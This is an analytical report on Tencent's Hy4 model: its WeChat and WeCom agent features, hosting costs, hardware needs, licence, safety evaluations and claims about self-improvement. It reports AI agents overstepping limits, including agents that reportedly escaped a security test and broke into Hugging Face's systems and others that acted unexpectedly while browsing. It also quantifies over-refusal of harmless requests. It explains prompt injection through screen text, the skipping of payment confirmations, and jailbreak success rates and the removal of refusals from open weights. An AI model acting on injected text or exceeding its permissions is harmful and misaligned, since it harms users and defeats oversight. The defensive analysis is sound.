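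Developers of WeChat mini-programs face a choice similar to the one between using the screen and using the command line. 钛媒体 describes an automatic mode, in which the developer gives permission and WeChat's AI learns to operate the existing pages. In development mode, the developer splits the service into separate functions, such as finding a shop, finding a drink and placing an order, and writes instructions for combining them. This takes more work, but the AI has to guess less. For example, it has to pass on a product's exact number instead of interpreting the name the customer used. In late October, developers couldn't yet submit this kind of mini-program for general release.

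In press trials, Xiaowei handled short tasks such as ordering a coffee fairly well, but did noticeably worse on tasks with more than three steps. It is therefore still far from being able to plan a trip.

Tencent also plans to let phones' own assistants send commands to WeChat. Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, names Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as the phone makers set to support this.

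### WeCom

Hy4 plays a larger part in WeCom, Tencent's workplace version of WeChat, where it runs the built-in assistant, Dayuan, according to IT168. Through WorkBuddy, it can also draw on a user's WeCom chats, emails, documents, calendar and meetings. Tencent says Hy4 uses these to follow several projects at once, list unfinished tasks, flag meetings that need preparation and watch deadlines. The announcement describes Hy4 reading information and reminding users, but not sending messages or accepting invitations by itself.

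| Feature | Status | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating desktop WeChat through computer use | Computer use launched 4 November; one reviewer's trial worked | Hy4 |
| WeCom's assistant, Dayuan | Available | Hy4 |
| WeCom data in WorkBuddy | Announced as available 4 November | Hy4 |
| "Projects", for teams in WorkBuddy | Still to come on 4 November | Hy4 |
| Xiaowei in WeChat | Limited test on 18 November | WeLM and DeepSeek, reportedly |
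| Mini-programs through Xiaowei | Selected companies testing; general submissions closed in late October | WeLM and DeepSeek, reportedly |
| WeChat commands from phone assistants | Planned in June | Not stated |

### Permissions, payments and misleading text

An agent that works through the screen can normally do anything the logged-in user can. If Hy4 can open WeChat to summarise one group, it can also open and write in every other conversation. A mini-program function is easier to limit, because a function that looks up shops can only look up shops.

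Payments need a person's consent at the moment of purchase. In 钛媒体's example, a request for an iced coffee leads to a confirmation page, where the customer decides whether to go on. This safeguard depends partly on wording. Under the developers' rules, a function must return a message saying that it has found the order and that the AI should show a confirmation card and wait for the customer's click. If the message contains only the instruction to show the card, the AI may skip the confirmation. It would be safer for the payment system itself to refuse any order the customer hasn't approved, whatever the AI does.

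Text on the screen can also misdirect an agent. The model receives its user's instructions and the words on a web page as one sequence of tokens, and only its training leads it to obey the first and just read the second. Someone who can put text in front of the agent, in an email, a shared document or a group chat, may be able to give it orders. Hy4 can read writing inside images, so a filter that checks only ordinary text would miss some of these attempts. The danger is greatest when an agent can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages, as an assistant with full access to a WeChat account can.

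智东西 found that Hy4 rarely acted without permission in its office trials, but nobody was trying to mislead the model. A company can run a harmless test of this by putting an instruction in a document to add a particular word to any summary. If the word appears in Hy4's summary, the model has followed an instruction from the document. Passing a few such tests doesn't show that an agent is safe, since a determined attacker will try many wordings. It is better to give the agent its own account with access to only the files it needs, and to have a person approve anything it sends, deletes or buys.

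## Downloading, running and renting the model

Users can open Hy4 in one of Tencent's apps, pay Tencent Cloud for it by the token, rent it from another host, or download the weights and run them. An app takes minutes to set up. Running the weights in the formats Tencent published for the preview requires a server with eight large chips.

### Tencent's apps and cloud

WorkBuddy is the easiest way to try Hy4 as an agent because it includes the harness, but Tencent decides how much each customer can use. Many users reached their limits on launch day, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026). The next day, Tencent said it had expanded the computing capacity behind Hy4 tenfold and raised the free allowances. A company that depends on the agent every day should still have a second way to reach the model.

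Tencent Cloud sells access through an API, and the customer supplies the harness. Hy4's standard prices are the same as the preview's. A million tokens cost $0.834 as new input, $0.042 as cached input and $2.501 as output. Cached input is text the host processed in an earlier request and still has in its KV cache. Hy4 flash costs roughly a tenth as much per token, going by the figures in Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs*.

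### Renting from another host

Other companies can sell access to Hy4 because its licence allows commercial use. *Tencent Hy4 is live on Together AI* announced that Together AI, an American cloud company, hosts the model. In the company's tests, Hy4 extracted and rebuilt a chart from an image and generated a browser game from a single prompt. Because these are a seller's demonstrations, they show that the features can work on its service but not how often they do. Customers should check the price of cached input, the context limit and the numerical precision of the weights before signing up with any host.

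The preview's hosts differ much more in speed than in price, so price is a poor way to choose between them. OpenRouter's *Tencent: Hy4 preview* listed five hosts at one point, of which four charged the same and the fifth charged 10% less. Their speeds ranged from 24 to 71 tokens per second, and the delay before the first token ranged from 1.18 to 3.30 seconds. Speed and delay both change with the load on each host.

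A high output limit can leave too little room for a long document. Some serving programs, including vLLM, require the input and the maximum output to fit into the context window together. GMI Cloud, another host, allowed the preview 665,536 output tokens by default, which under that rule would leave only about 383,000 tokens for the input. The server may refuse a longer document until the user lowers the limit.

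### What one agent run costs

On the day the preview came out, Weigert (2026), who works for GMI Cloud, published token counts for two programming jobs in *Hy4: Two Games, 185 Steps, and 51 Tests It Wrote Itself*. For the larger job, the preview got a one-paragraph description of a side-scrolling platform game and an empty folder. It built the game in 116 steps, with 1,634 lines of code in the main file, and the first version ran. At the standard prices, the job would cost 93 cents:

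| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 193,793 | $0.834 | $0.162 |
| Reasoning | 73,349 | $2.501 | $0.183 |
| Other output | 53,328 | $2.501 | $0.133 |
| Cached input | 10,664,768 | $0.042 | $0.448 |
| Total | | | $0.926 |

Almost half of the cost was for cached input, because the harness resent the whole conversation at every step, an average of about 92,000 tokens each time. If the host had charged the full input price for those tokens, the job would have cost $9.37.

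The price of cached input therefore matters more to an agent's user than the headline price. CloudPrice's price comparison, *Hy4 preview*, lists the usual input and output prices for the host Novita when used through Hugging Face, but no price for cached input. If that means cached input gets no discount, the same job would cost ten times as much there.

Changing hosts during a job is also expensive, because the new host has not cached the conversation. OpenRouter can choose a host automatically by price, speed or a balance of the two. If it switched hosts at an average step of Weigert's job, rereading the conversation would cost 7.7 cents instead of 0.4. It is better to use one host for the whole job.

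The same number of tokens would still cost 93 cents with Hy4, because the prices haven't changed, but Hy4 may use more of them. Tencent's cost ratios for WorkIndex tasks imply that Hy4 costs about one and a half times as much per task as the preview. If that ratio held here, this job would cost about $1.43.

Other tasks cost very different amounts. Weigert's second job, an animated 3D character, took 69 steps and would cost 62 cents. TechNode reported that Tencent cited a cost of about 78 cents per task for Hy4 in Artificial Analysis's tests. EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) reports Tencent's claim that an automated task costs about 24 times as much on Hy4 as on the smaller model, or roughly 0.9 yuan (13 cents). A company can make a better estimate by logging the four token counts for ten of its own tasks.

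### Over-long reasoning

Reasoning made up 58% of the tokens the preview generated in the first job and 62% in the second. At these prices, it accounts for only about a fifth of the bill in the first job and a quarter in the second, not most of what the customer pays, as Weigert wrote it does. A harness that resends old reasoning would also add to the cached input.

The delay is the bigger problem. The table shows estimated times for the first job at three of the hosts on OpenRouter, excluding the time spent running tools.

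| Host | Delay per step | Tokens per second | Whole job | Spent on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.18 s | 71 | 32 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10% cheaper | 3.30 s | 30 | 77 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Slowest | 1.80 s | 24 | 91 minutes | 51 minutes |

The cheaper host would save nine cents and take 45 minutes longer.

Tencent has known about over-long reasoning since the preview, and the Hunyuan team calls it the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training, as Yicai Global reported. The way reinforcement learning works helps to explain why. If training rewards only a correct final answer, another round of checking can help the model and never costs it anything. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length:

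reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × (thousands of tokens used).

With λ at 0.01, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. That would stop a model from debating trivial details, such as whether a pelican needs sunglasses, but it would also stop it from spending 10,000 tokens to raise its chance on a hard proof from 20% to 28%, which a mathematician would consider worthwhile. A smaller λ would allow the extra reasoning on the proof, but also more waste on easy questions. Ideally the model would judge a question's difficulty before starting, but it often can't until it has done some of the work.

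Checking isn't always wasteful, either. In Weigert's second job, the preview wrote 51 unrequested automatic tests, all of which passed. It couldn't see images, so tests were one of the few ways it could check a 3D character. Someone who only wanted a quick sketch would still have paid for the tests.

Users can turn off the preview's reasoning for simple steps, such as renaming files, and leave it on for planning and debugging. A cap on output tokens is riskier, because a model that hits the cap while reasoning may return no answer, and the host still charges for the tokens.

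### Why the same weights behave differently

Two hosts can download identical files and still deliver different answers, one reason being that they run the model at different numerical precision. MapleHill Labs' *Hy3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Tencent as running Hy3, the previous model, with eight-bit numbers, and GMI Cloud as running it with sixteen-bit numbers and charging about 70% more. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the model's scores for the next token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model writes, and everything after that may differ.

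The software around the model can cause bigger problems. Hy4 preview writes a tool call as text in its own format, and a parser turns that text into a command the harness can carry out. If a host uses the wrong parser, or its parser has a bug, the call may fail even when the model chose the right tool. Hosts may also set a different temperature, turn reasoning off by default, limit the context or add their own instructions.

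A customer can check for such faults by sending the same 50 tasks, some with tool calls, to the host and to Tencent's API with the same settings. The answers won't match word for word, but a clear difference in the number of correct answers or failed tool calls is a reason to ask the host about its setup.

### Where the data goes

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the host's server, but the server normally has to decrypt it for the model. The customer therefore relies on the host's contract and security to keep the prompt private. The contract should say whether the host stores prompts and for how long, whether it trains models on them, and in which countries it processes them. With OpenRouter, two companies handle the prompt, so both companies' terms apply.

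Through WeCom, WorkBuddy has access to more information than most customers would paste into a chatbot. Tencent uses conversations in its products to find faults in its models, so business customers should ask whether their contracts exclude their conversations from this use.

The host's nationality matters too. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. A European company that sends customers' personal data to either kind of host remains responsible for it under EU law and needs a legal basis for the transfer.

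A company that runs the weights itself can keep everything on its own premises. The weights are numbers and can't send data anywhere, but the software used with them can. A web search, for instance, reveals the query to the search provider. vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* also includes a command with an option that lets code bundled with a download run on the server. It is safest to download from Tencent's official accounts, have someone read that code and block the server's internet access.

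### What the licence allows

Tencent published the preview and Hy4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, without paying Tencent. The licence also covers any Tencent patents that the model would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection.

The conditions apply mainly to people who distribute copies. Those people have to include the licence, say which files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. A company that uses Hy4 internally, or sells access without handing over the weights, isn't distributing copies. It can also fine-tune the model and keep the result private, or license its changes on its own terms.

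The licence gives no right to use Tencent's trademarks and no warranty. If Hy4 reproduces a copyrighted passage from its training data, the licence doesn't protect the user from a claim by the copyright owner.

Tencent put the preview's weights on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and on the Chinese sites ModelScope, GitCode and CNB. For Hy4, the place to start is Tencent's GitHub repository. The preview is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second and about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second.

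### How many chips the weights need

The chips have to hold all the weights, plus a KV cache for each conversation and some working space. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the preview and its draft layer take up 1,560 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 2,304 and can hold the model. The older B200 has about 180, so eight of them have about 1,440, which is too little.

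vLLM lists the preview for eight B300s or sixteen B200s, although nine B200s would in theory have enough memory. This is because servers usually come with eight chips, and the software divides each large matrix equally among them. The preview's 64 attention heads can be split evenly among eight or sixteen chips but not nine.

Tencent also offers the preview in an eight-bit format called MXFP8, which needs about half as much memory. In this format, each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. Including those factors, the files should take about 800 gigabytes. On eight of AMD's MI325X chips, vLLM measured 117 gigabytes of weights per chip, or 936 in total. The total is presumably higher because some parts remain in 16 bits and each chip needs its own copy of others.

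| Version | Weights | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,560 GB | 8 B300 or 16 B200 |
| 8-bit | About 800 GB on paper, 936 GB measured across eight chips | 8 B200, MI325X or MI355X |
| 4-bit | About 400 GB | 8 H100 |

On eight of AMD's MI355X chips, vLLM reports that the eight-bit version leaves room for only 1.21 full context windows. A full window needs a cache of roughly 100 gigabytes and the chips have 2,304 gigabytes in all, so there would be room for ten or more windows if each cache were stored only once. Each chip probably keeps a complete copy, because all 64 heads share the same compressed record of each token and it can't be divided among the chips by head.

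That still comes to about 1.27 million tokens, enough for about 13 agents running at once with 92,000 tokens each. By the same calculation, the 16-bit version on eight B300s has room for only about half a full context window, unless the software stores the cache in eight bits as well.

Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Hopper, has no built-in support for MXFP8, although eight Hopper H200s have enough memory for the eight-bit weights, with little to spare. A user on the preview's Hugging Face page has asked Tencent for an eight-bit version suited to Hopper.

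### Serving the model

vLLM and SGLang do the same job. Each loads the weights across the chips, combines requests from different users, manages their caches and provides an API in the format OpenAI uses. An application written for OpenAI's models can therefore often switch to the preview by changing the address and the model's name.

Tencent provides a ready-made software package for each program, and a single command starts the preview. The command must name the right parsers for tool calls and reasoning, and it can also turn on the draft layer. SGLang's guide marks a configuration as verified if somebody has run it from start to finish. If the user changes the configuration, the label switches to "Not Verified", so a company can check its setup before renting 16 chips.

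vLLM's command also turns on HPC-Ops, Tencent's own code for speeding up attention and the experts. vLLM (2026), in *vLLM × HPC-Ops*, reported that the code for the experts ran on average 1.59 times as fast as two alternatives when eight chips shared each expert. The strongest results came from the H20, a Hopper chip, and the test of a complete model used Hy3, which has a different kind of attention. An owner of B300 chips shouldn't expect the same gain with Hy4.

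These commands are for the preview. TechNode reports that Tencent supplies separate vLLM and SGLang instructions with Hy4's weights. Those are better suited to the final version, which also processes images and may need newer software. The memory figures above should be close for Hy4, since its language backbone is the same size, but its vision component needs some extra memory.

### What heavy compression costs

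Tencent's toolkit AngelSlim can compress models further by storing parameters in fewer bits. Each bit removed halves the number of values a parameter can take, from 256 with eight bits to 16 with four and 4 with two. If the values are evenly spaced over the same range, the gaps between them are 17 times as wide with four bits as with eight, and 85 times as wide with two. Good methods reduce the resulting errors by giving small groups of parameters their own scale and keeping the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Four-bit models often score almost as well as the original on ordinary tests, but two-bit models usually score much worse.

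vLLM's guide reports that the eight-bit preview scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whether the experts stayed in eight bits or the software converted them back to 16 while loading. This shows that the faster method does no harm on that test. It doesn't measure what the original compression cost, because both runs started from the eight-bit files.

A short test can also miss damage that matters when the model works as an agent. If compression lowered the reliability of each step from 99.5% to 99%, a test of single questions would barely show the difference, but the chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake would fall from 61% to 37%. A company that wants to use a four-bit copy should compare it with the eight-bit version on its own long tasks.

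### Fine-tuning

Tencent provides fine-tuning guides for both the preview and Hy4. Training every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its weight, the direction in which to change it, and a running record of earlier changes. For 770 billion parameters, that is about 12.3 terabytes, or at least 43 B300 chips, not counting working space.

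A common alternative, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. An expert's matrix of 6,144 by 2,048 has 12.6 million numbers. Two matrices with an inner width of 16 have 16 × (6,144 + 2,048) = 131,072, about 1% as many. The server still has to hold the full model, but the additional memory for training shrinks accordingly. LoRA is often enough to teach a model a company's report format or way of using its tools, but facts that change every month are better supplied as documents.

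### When running it yourself saves money

If a server with eight MI355X chips ran 13 copies of Weigert's first job at once, each as fast as at the quickest host on OpenRouter, it would finish about 24 jobs an hour. A host would charge about $22 for those jobs. With enough work to keep the server that busy day and night, running the model would save money only if the server, its electricity and the people who look after it cost less than $22 an hour in total. At a quarter of that workload, the limit is under $6. A company with ordinary office hours will probably pay more to run Hy4 itself than to rent it, so it needs another reason to do so, such as files that can't leave the building.

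## Safety testing, and Hy4's part in developing AI models

Anyone who downloads Hy4 decides which of Tencent's safeguards to keep. Tencent therefore had to settle most questions about misuse before it published the weights on 20 November, because it can do very little about misuse now.

### What changes when the weights are public

The host of a model can filter each request and answer, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking for something dangerous. If someone finds a way around the model's refusals, the host can change the model for every user at once. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model however they like, including for cyberattacks.

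| Safeguard | On a hosted service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Present if the host runs one | Absent unless the user adds one |
| Logs and account bans | Possible | None |
| Correction after release | Reaches every user | Reaches only users who choose to install it |
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present until someone trains them out |
| Knowledge left out of the training data | Missing | Missing until someone supplies it |

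The only protections built into the weights are the model's refusals and the gaps in its knowledge. Refusals are the weaker of the two. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank CFG, warns that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that others can fine-tune it to get around its safeguards.

Attackers may not even need to fine-tune. In May 2026, the safety research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large open-weight model, with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area. One publicly available method, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged. Tencent may have trained Hy4's refusals better, but these results show that a capable open model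 can come with refusals that hardly work.

Even good refusals give less protection in a downloaded copy, because nobody limits the number of attempts. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, and each attempt is independent. Then 69 attempts give an even chance of getting an answer, and 300 give a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A company hosting the model would have many opportunities to notice 300 such requests.

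Gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to undo than refusals. To remove a refusal, an attacker only has to change how the model responds using knowledge it already has. Teaching a missing skill is possible, but it takes suitable data, a way of grading the attempts and much more computing. For example, on 27 November, the Chinese security team MopMonk AI released a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with further training in cybersecurity. It solved 211 tasks (24.3%) on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws in a closed environment, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！* (2026). That was nearly 60% more than the original model, so the original must have solved about 15%.

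MopMonk AI presents its model as a tool for defenders, and attackers could use the same approach. Hy4 is too large for an attacker with only a laptop, but a group that can rent a large server could run it.

### What Tencent did before the release

Tencent limited Hy4's hacking ability mainly through the choice of training data. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists three kinds of material that Tencent filtered out:

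- **Exploit development**, which means writing code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't want.
- **Reverse engineering**, which means working out what a finished program does without its original source code.
- **Penetration testing**, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

Tencent said in its announcement that it trained Hy4 on defensive security data, which covers work such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. According to 钛媒体, Tencent also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and had testers try to make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.

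Moonshot had taken a similar approach in October. It removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement-learning tasks it used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest standard, since it allows a model as good at hacking as the best one already available.

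Filtering training data can't remove everything an attacker would use, because much of it is ordinary technical skill. Vals AI found Hy4 far better than the preview at using a command line. That probably also makes it more useful for breaking into systems, even if its training data included no instructions for doing so.

The stage at which Tencent filtered the data also matters. Developers normally teach refusals in post-training, so the Hy4 base model, which Tencent also published, presumably has few or none. If Tencent filtered the pre-training text, the base model lacks the dangerous material too. If it filtered only the post-training data, someone can avoid both the filtering and the refusals by starting from the base model.

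Tencent published the preview's weights ten weeks before it announced the limits on hacking ability with the final version. Tencent security specialists helped build the preview's training data, according to 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026), though their contribution may have been purely defensive. If the preview is better than the final version at exploiting flaws, attackers can use it instead, and Tencent can't withdraw it. Comparing the two models on ExploitGym would show whether this is a real problem.

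### What the safety tests found

Tencent summarised its test results at the launch and published a safety evaluation card with the weights. Its own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of people hacking programs or getting around their protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Tencent also found that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that the company considers the model's biological abilities well below high-risk thresholds.

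These are conclusions by the company that wanted to release the model. They may well be right, but how much they are worth depends on the details of the tests. Anyone relying on the card should look for the answers to these questions:

- Which tests did Tencent use, and what did Hy4 score? "Well below" a threshold means little without the threshold.
- Did the testers switch off or train out the refusals first? If a model declines a dangerous question, the test has measured its willingness to answer, not its ability. With open weights, ability is what counts.
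- Did they try further training in the dangerous subject? MopMonk AI's result suggests that a test of the model as released can badly underestimate what it can become.
- Did the model have search, tools and many attempts, as a determined user would give it?
- Did anyone outside Tencent run the tests or see the full results?

The outside scores from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis don't fill this gap, because they don't test whether Hy4 refuses harmful requests.

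Biology deserves the most care, because a single mistake could do enormous harm. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that give serious help with biological attacks, while the world lacks the defences to cope, would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. This corresponds to about 100,000 expected deaths a year, with each life valued at $1 million to $10 million. Publishing the weights would make up for this only if it raised economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1% more than offering the same model only through hosted services, which the author doubts it would.

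If Tencent's assessment is correct, this argument doesn't apply to Hy4, but it could soon apply to a successor. In November, Yao warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology that could speed up drug discovery but also create risks of bioweapons and new pandemics, according to BigGo Finance. Tencent expects its next generation of models to be much larger. A margin of safety that is comfortable now could disappear within one or two models, so Tencent will have to measure it again before publishing each one.

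Agents can also cause harm when nobody asks them to. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had behaved unexpectedly while browsing the web, searching for information in Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Tencent was using the agents to test other companies' models. It said that its own Hunyuan models weren't involved and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, according to InternetUA. It promised tighter control of agents' internet access and closer monitoring. The incident is a reason to check whether the card covers unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, though it isn't evidence against Hy4. Hy4 is meant to operate computers, and misleading text on a screen can misdirect it even when its user is honest.

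### Do the limits hurt defenders?

During the Reddit session on 21 November, a developer objected that the filtering would hurt the people who protect computer systems, and that restricting reverse engineering in particular would hinder malware analysis and forensics (the investigation of a system after a break-in). The team replied that, in its evaluation, Hy4 is strong at finding flaws and relatively weak at exploiting them. It also conceded that excessive refusal remains an important problem to fix. The only detailed account of this exchange is the AI-written article in 钛媒体, so the exact wording needs checking against the thread. Reuters independently confirms the filtering, including that of reverse engineering.

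The reply is fairly reassuring for someone who maintains a program. A maintainer with the source code wants to find and fix the flaw, and rarely needs a working attack.

Skill at finding flaws in a company's own code doesn't help a malware analyst much. An analyst usually starts with a suspicious program and no source code, and has to work out what it does, which files it changes and where it sends data. This is reverse engineering, one of the subjects Tencent filtered out, so Hy4 could be poor at it even if it is excellent at finding flaws. Weakness at exploitation is also a handicap for a security team with a thousand reported flaws, because the team needs to know which ones an attacker could use so that it can fix those first.

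The reply also doesn't show that Hy4 is of little use to attackers, who can find flaws with one tool and exploit them with another. In an invented example, Hy4 finds a usable flaw in half of the programs it examines and can exploit one in ten of those flaws, so alone it succeeds against 5% of the programs. If the attacker passes the flaws to a specialised model that can exploit one in four, the figure rises to 12.5%. China's draft export controls on AI hacking technology, published in October, also treat finding flaws as sensitive. They would ban exports of technology for generating malware and restrict tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*.

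Companies with closed models can avoid this trade-off by giving different people different versions. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected trusted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Tencent can't do that with published weights, because everyone gets the same file. It could still keep a less restricted version on its own cloud for security firms it has checked.

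That would help only those whom Tencent is willing to trust, and defenders have reasons to want their own model. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A Chinese model helped stop the attack when American models' guard rails failed, according to the opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026). Wei concludes that closed models aren't inherently safer. This is a single case, but a team under attack would clearly rather not have to apply for access first.

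On balance, the filtering seems defensible. It should delay people who lack the skill or money to retrain a model of this size, and a ready-made tool would help them the most. But it disadvantages small security teams, which can't afford to retrain the model either. A large security company can add the missing skills itself, as MopMonk AI did with DeepSeek's model, and the licence allows this.

### Refusing too much

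Excessive refusals are a separate problem from missing knowledge, because the model may decline questions it can answer. They mostly affect honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. Open weights make that share higher, because people with harmful requests have the strongest motive to train the refusals out.

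钛媒体 gives no refusal rate for Hy4. A company can get a rough figure by giving Hy4 100 ordinary requests from its security, medical or legal staff and counting how many it declines. If it declines none, the true rate is probably below 3%. Five or more refusals would be a nuisance in daily work. Fine-tuning on a few hundred properly answered examples may fix this, but it can also weaken refusals the company wants to keep, so the company should repeat its safety checks afterwards.

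### What Tencent means by self-improvement

Tencent says Hy4 is advancing into "the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement". The term normally describes a loop in which an AI system helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next, so progress speeds up. Tencent's examples are more limited.

Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* (2026) reports that the Hy4 preview proposed approaches, ran experiments and used the resulting code, logs and feedback to plan further experiments. 字母榜 lists four areas in which it took part: training methods, data strategy, evaluation and the low-level code that runs on the chips. Partly trained versions presumably did this work, since a model can't help plan its own training before it exists.

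Tencent used its model more like an extra member of the research staff, which 字母榜 contrasts with what two rivals call self-improvement. Z.ai improved the training material for GLM-5.3 by using AI to turn real engineers' work into training tasks, keeping only those that a second AI had solved. DeepSeek leaves the model itself unchanged, but its agent software adds missing tools during a job and removes them afterwards.

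The only measured result for the preview is an increase in speed. The preview looked for bottlenecks in the software that runs the model and helped to remove them. The methods included improving how the chips exchange data and operator fusion, which combines several calculations so that the chip doesn't have to store and reload the results in between. Channel Insider reports that throughput rose by 31.8% over Tencent's baseline, which means each token took about 24% less chip time (1 − 1/1.318).

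The saving is useful, but it makes the model cheaper to run, not more intelligent. It can help training indirectly, because the model generates an enormous number of attempts during reinforcement learning. If generating them takes half the time, a 31.8% gain in throughput shortens the reinforcement learning run by about 12%. How impressive the gain is also depends on the baseline, because engineers can often speed up new, untuned software by a third in a few weeks, but getting the same gain from code that experts have already optimised is much harder.

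For the final version, Tencent names three results, all of which used Hyra 2.0, a harness for this kind of research work:

| Result | What it is | Could it help to build a better Hy4? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster pre-training systems | Improved infrastructure for smaller models with the same architecture | Yes, if the improvements also work at full size |
| HyCell | A model that represents single cells as lists of numbers | No |
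| HyPDE | A model of physical fields | No |

HyCell works with measurements of individual cells, typically the activity of thousands of genes in each. A good representation gives similar cells similar numbers, so that biologists can sort cells by type or see how a disease changes them. The PDE in HyPDE presumably stands for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or air pressure vary over space and time. Solving them step by step can take a computer days, but a trained model can often produce a good approximation much faster.

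Tencent has published both, and they may be valuable to scientists. They are evidence that Hy4 can help with research on AI models. But neither is a language model or does AI research, so neither can in turn help develop new AI models. HyCell also shows a limit of safety testing, because testers who check Hy4's answers about biology learn nothing about the biological models that people build with it.

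Of these results, only the work on pre-training infrastructure could help train the next Hy model. Tencent's announcement doesn't include the size of the improvement. A method that helps a small model on a few dozen chips may also fail on thousands, where communication between chips takes up more of the time.

### How much people directed

Tencent describes HyCell and HyPDE as models "developed with" Hy4 and Hyra 2.0. That could mean researchers chose the problem, data and design while Hy4 wrote the code, or that they set a goal and left Hy4 to work alone for a week. Channel Insider cautions that the preview's results don't mean the model can redesign itself without human oversight.

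The division of labour matters because the human share limits how far AI can speed up the whole. If AI makes a share s of the work a times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / [(1 − s) + s / a]

times as fast. If Hy4 did a fifth of the work ten times as fast as people, the project would be 1.22 times as fast. If it did four fifths, the project would be 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast help with a fifth of the work couldn't raise the total beyond 1.25. So the most informative thing Tencent could publish would be a log of one project, with the hours people spent, the decisions they made and the number of Hy4's experiments they threw away.

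When a Reddit user asked whether Hy4 could develop the next generation by itself, the team answered that Hy4's capacity for recursive self-improvement was still at an early stage, 钛媒体 reports. The team has built internal tests for the relevant abilities and is working on Hyra 3.0. A team member also placed Hy4 at 2.5 on Levels of AGI, a five-level scale from Google DeepMind researchers on which level 2 corresponds to a typical skilled adult and level 3 to an expert. The team's answer about self-improvement fits Tencent's published examples, in which Hy4 speeds up parts of the research but there is no sign yet that one generation has made the next arrive sooner.

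## Why Tencent publishes weights and whether it will continue

Anyone who builds on Hy4 can keep using it, because Tencent can't revoke the Apache 2.0 licence on copies people already have. But the licence doesn't oblige Tencent to publish the next model. That decision will depend mostly on what Tencent gains from publishing, and some of those gains would shrink if its models became the best available.

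### Is Tencent the second giant to do this?

Tencent said in its third-quarter results that Hy4 was on the level of China's top models, according to 新华财经's *腾讯第三季度股东应占盈利636亿元 称WorkBuddy已成为中国使用量最高AI产品* (2026). It is only partly right to call Tencent the second Chinese technology and cloud giant, after Alibaba, to bet on open weights at the frontier.

"Frontier" has to mean the frontier of open models. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Hy4 scored 35 and the best closed model in November scored 65. "Giant" also matters, because it leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, smaller companies that have published models at least as strong. Among the giants, the record looks like this:

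| Company | Large models with published weights | Models offered only as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (April 2025), Qwen3.5-397B (February 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen3-Max-Thinking (January 2026) |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large, 389 billion parameters (November 2024); Hy3 and Hy4 (2026) | Hunyuan TurboS and T1 (2025) |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5, up to 424 billion parameters (June 2025) | ERNIE 5.0 (November 2025) |
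| ByteDance | Seed-OSS, 36 billion parameters (August 2025) | Its main Doubao models of 2025 |

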